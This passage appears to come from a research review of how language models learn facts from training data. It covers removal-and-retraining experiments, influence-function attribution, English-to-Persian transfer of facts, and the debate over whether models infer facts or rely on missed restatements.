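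For each of these facts that the full model knew, they removed every sentence that contained both names, including alternative names and words such as "French" for France. They also removed sentences with only one of the names if that name had fewer than 30,000 mentions in the corpus. This was a much more thorough removal than taking out only the sentences that state the fact, but it had surprisingly little effect:

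| Corpus | Facts with enough support | Known by the full model | Change after filtering | Known only by the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3,221 | 20.5% | −3.2 points | 261 |
| Common Corpus | 601 | 18.8% | −3.7 points | 52 |

The filtered model both lost and gained more facts than the net change in accuracy suggests. The Wikipedia percentages imply that the full model knew about 660 facts and the filtered model about 100 fewer. Since 261 of the original facts were lost, the filtered model must have correctly answered about 160 others that the full model had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues trace some of these gains to competition between answers. For example, removing "Warsaw" eliminated a wrong answer that had ranked above "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic.

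Some of the other changes are probably noise, because each model came from a single training run and the full and filtered models received their data in different orders. The filtered model lost 261 of the 660 facts (40%), so most facts survived even if filtering caused every loss. If chance caused about as many losses as there were gains, filtering removed only about 100 facts.

The criterion for losing a fact was also easy to meet. A model counted as knowing a fact only if it answered correctly in all three templates, so the filtered model lost a fact by failing in just one. It may therefore still have answered correctly in the other two templates for some of the 261 facts. Sindlinger and colleagues tried other definitions of learning, and their conclusions did not change substantially.

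They then ran influence functions on the 261 and 52 facts that only the full models knew, the ones whose removed sentences had apparently made a difference. To save compute, they scored a sample of five million sentences together with each fact's own sentences. They ranked each training sentence by the difference between its influence on the right answer and on a wrong one:

ΔI(d) = I(d, right answer) − I(d, wrong answer)

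Subtracting the two should cancel influence on the question's general form. But the best Precision@10 was 26% on Wikipedia and 35% on Common Corpus, so only about three of the top ten sentences contained both names. TrackStar did best on facts, and K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC, did nearly as well.

BM25 did worse than these methods, but the comparison was unfair to it. The right and wrong statements differ only in the answer's name, so subtracting one BM25 score from the other amounts to searching for that name alone. When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences using only the right statement, BM25 improved substantially.

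They also examined what K-FAC had put in its top ten for the Wikipedia model. The categories overlap:

| Type of sentence | Share of the top ten |
|---|---|
| Contains only one of the fact's two names | 66% |
| Contains both names | 19% |
| Has no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." | 22% |
| States the same relation about something else, such as Germany's capital | 4–9% |
| Uses the relation's wording without either name | 2–13% |

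Most of the fragments without a verb contained one of the right names. Sindlinger and colleagues think these fragments rank highly because the method scales all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short sentence a lot of weight. On C4, leaving out this scaling had favoured long, irrelevant passages. Both problems come from combining the evidence in a whole text into one gradient, which also obscured the relevant tokens in CATT's documents.

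Grammar was easier to trace than facts. When the same researchers removed all sentences with a given construction, such as "any" or "ever" in a negative context, the larger models' accuracy usually fell to chance or below. For one construction, up to 86% of the top ten training sentences contained it. The poor results on facts therefore can't be due entirely to the size of the models or to the influence functions. A fact seems harder to isolate in a corpus than a grammatical construction.

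### From English text to a Persian question

Stating a fact in one language and asking about it in another is an extreme case of rewording. Oji and colleagues tested this with their 572-million-parameter English model after continuing its training on Persian text that never named the subjects of their test facts. Persian and English use different scripts and have almost no words in common, so the model could not rely on matching words to answer in Persian with facts it had learned in English.

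A little knowledge carried over. The model chose the right Persian answer for 39.9% of the facts it got right in English, compared with 24.4% of those it got wrong in English. Chance was 20%. Some facts being easier in both languages probably doesn't fully explain the 15.5-point difference, because the difference was only 3.4 points for the original English model. When the model trained on the full Persian text, it chose the right Persian answer for 59.7% of the facts it got right in English.

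The model did much better in Persian on subjects that the English text mentioned often. On subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions, it did little better in Persian than the original English model had. On those with between 100,000 and 10 million mentions, it correctly answered 46% to 51% of the Persian questions whose English versions it got right. This is discouraging for fact tracing, because a planted fact usually appears in far fewer documents. Results might be better with larger models or languages with a shared script, but the experiment didn't test them.

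Unfamiliar spellings of the names may also have weakened the transfer. Because all the subject's Persian sentences had been removed, the model had to recognise a Persian spelling that it had never trained on in that text. Restoring the names in neutral sentences didn't help, though this may have introduced other problems.

Oji and colleagues did not run an attribution method, but their setup would make a good ranking test because a Persian query gives BM25 almost nothing to match in English documents. An attribution method that found the right documents would have to use something other than shared words.

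### Missed restatements or indirect evidence

In these experiments, the models often still answered correctly about real facts after the text that seemed to state them was removed. The searches may have missed some restatements, or the models may have inferred the answers from other text. *Position* (2026), a paper about machine unlearning (the attempt to remove training data's influence from a finished model), notes that even a retrained model may answer correctly if duplicates, paraphrases or independent sources remain.

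Missed restatements are common. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled each passage of English Wikipedia with the people, places and other things it mentions. Their labels connect the Buffalo Bills football team with phrases such as "the Bills" and "the team", which a search for the full name would miss. For 66% to 80% of the things they tested, searching by these labels found more correct passages than searching for names.

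Adding alternative names to an ordinary search made it worse overall, because many names are ambiguous. "Buffalo", for example, can mean the team, the city or the animal. As the searches returned more passages, the share of correct ones fell to 27% for one search with alternative names, but stayed above 97% when searching by labels. An experimenter who removes documents by name must therefore either miss restatements or remove a lot of unrelated text.

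But the model may not learn equally well from every missed restatement. Among facts whose two names appeared together in more than 1,000 passages, Gottesman and colleagues found that those the model answered correctly were more often stated with both names in full. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the model learns less from a sentence such as "She was born there" than from one that names the person and the town.

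Missed restatements also don't easily explain the results of Sindlinger and colleagues. For a name with fewer than 30,000 mentions, they removed every sentence in which they could find it. A remaining sentence that calls Orla Venn "the glassblower" wouldn't help the model connect a fact to her name. If the filtered model still answered a question about such a person, it must have either learned from a form of the name that the search missed or guessed from other evidence. They don't report how many of the surviving facts involved such names.

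A model can infer a fact from indirect evidence. In an example from *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), a model that has lost the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano deduces it from the presence of a crater. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) therefore argues that removing a fact requires finding the related knowledge from which a model could reconstruct it.

Retraining experiments provide some evidence that this happens. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about six million Wikipedia articles and identified facts that seemed to appear in only one article. When they retrained the model without that article, it still favoured the right answer for some of these facts. They call these "inferred facts" and suggest that the model gets them from shared knowledge or a closely related article.

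Their evidence does not fully establish whether the model inferred the facts or saw restatements that they missed. They searched for repeated facts by automatically comparing meaning, which could have overlooked a second source. They also set a low threshold for counting a fact as predicted. The model only had to give the right answer a higher probability than the average of several plausible wrong ones, so it could pass even when a wrong answer was the most probable.

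Names can also provide indirect evidence. For example, a model may guess that an orchestra with "Munich" in its name is German. The Wikipedia results are consistent with the use of indirect evidence, since two-thirds of the most influential sentences contained only one of the two names. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models recalled facts that had no matching sentence in the training data. The earlier researchers attributed this to the models' general expectations about answers and to related facts.

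Which explanation matters more probably depends on the fact. Missed restatements clearly matter in Oji and colleagues' experiment, where removing all mentions of the subject lowered accuracy much more than removing only the sentences with both names. Guessing must matter more for languages, nationalities and product makers, which can often be guessed from a name, than for something arbitrary such as a date of birth. Several of the relations in Nadkarni and colleagues' experiment were easy to guess, so the weak effects of removal there are poor evidence that models can reconstruct arbitrary facts from scattered clues.

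A more drastic removal would leave the model with little to guess from. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models pretrained from scratch on text in which placeholders replace the names of people, places and events. These models can't connect facts with names, so the method blocks both restatements and indirect evidence. It therefore can't show which of the two would have supported an answer in an ordinary model.

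Planted facts could help show whether a model inferred a fact from clues or learned it from a missed restatement. An experimenter could add invented people to a pretraining corpus, with some birthplaces stated directly, some given only through clues, such as birth in a named district of the town, and some given both ways. Pretraining again without the third group's direct statements would show how well a model could infer those birthplaces from the clues alone. Missed restatements could not explain the result, because the experimenter would have written every document about these people.

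The cost of pretraining remains the main obstacle, but a model design by Ghosal and colleagues might reduce it. Their model has some neurons that are active for every article and others that are active only for particular articles. Facts found in a single article tend to be stored in that article's own neurons, and switching these off had nearly the same effect as retraining without the article. An experimenter could therefore test many removals on one trained model. Ghosal and colleagues have tried this only at 1 billion parameters, and they say its reliability for attribution has not yet been established. The experimenter also has to decide before training which documents can later be switched off together or separately.
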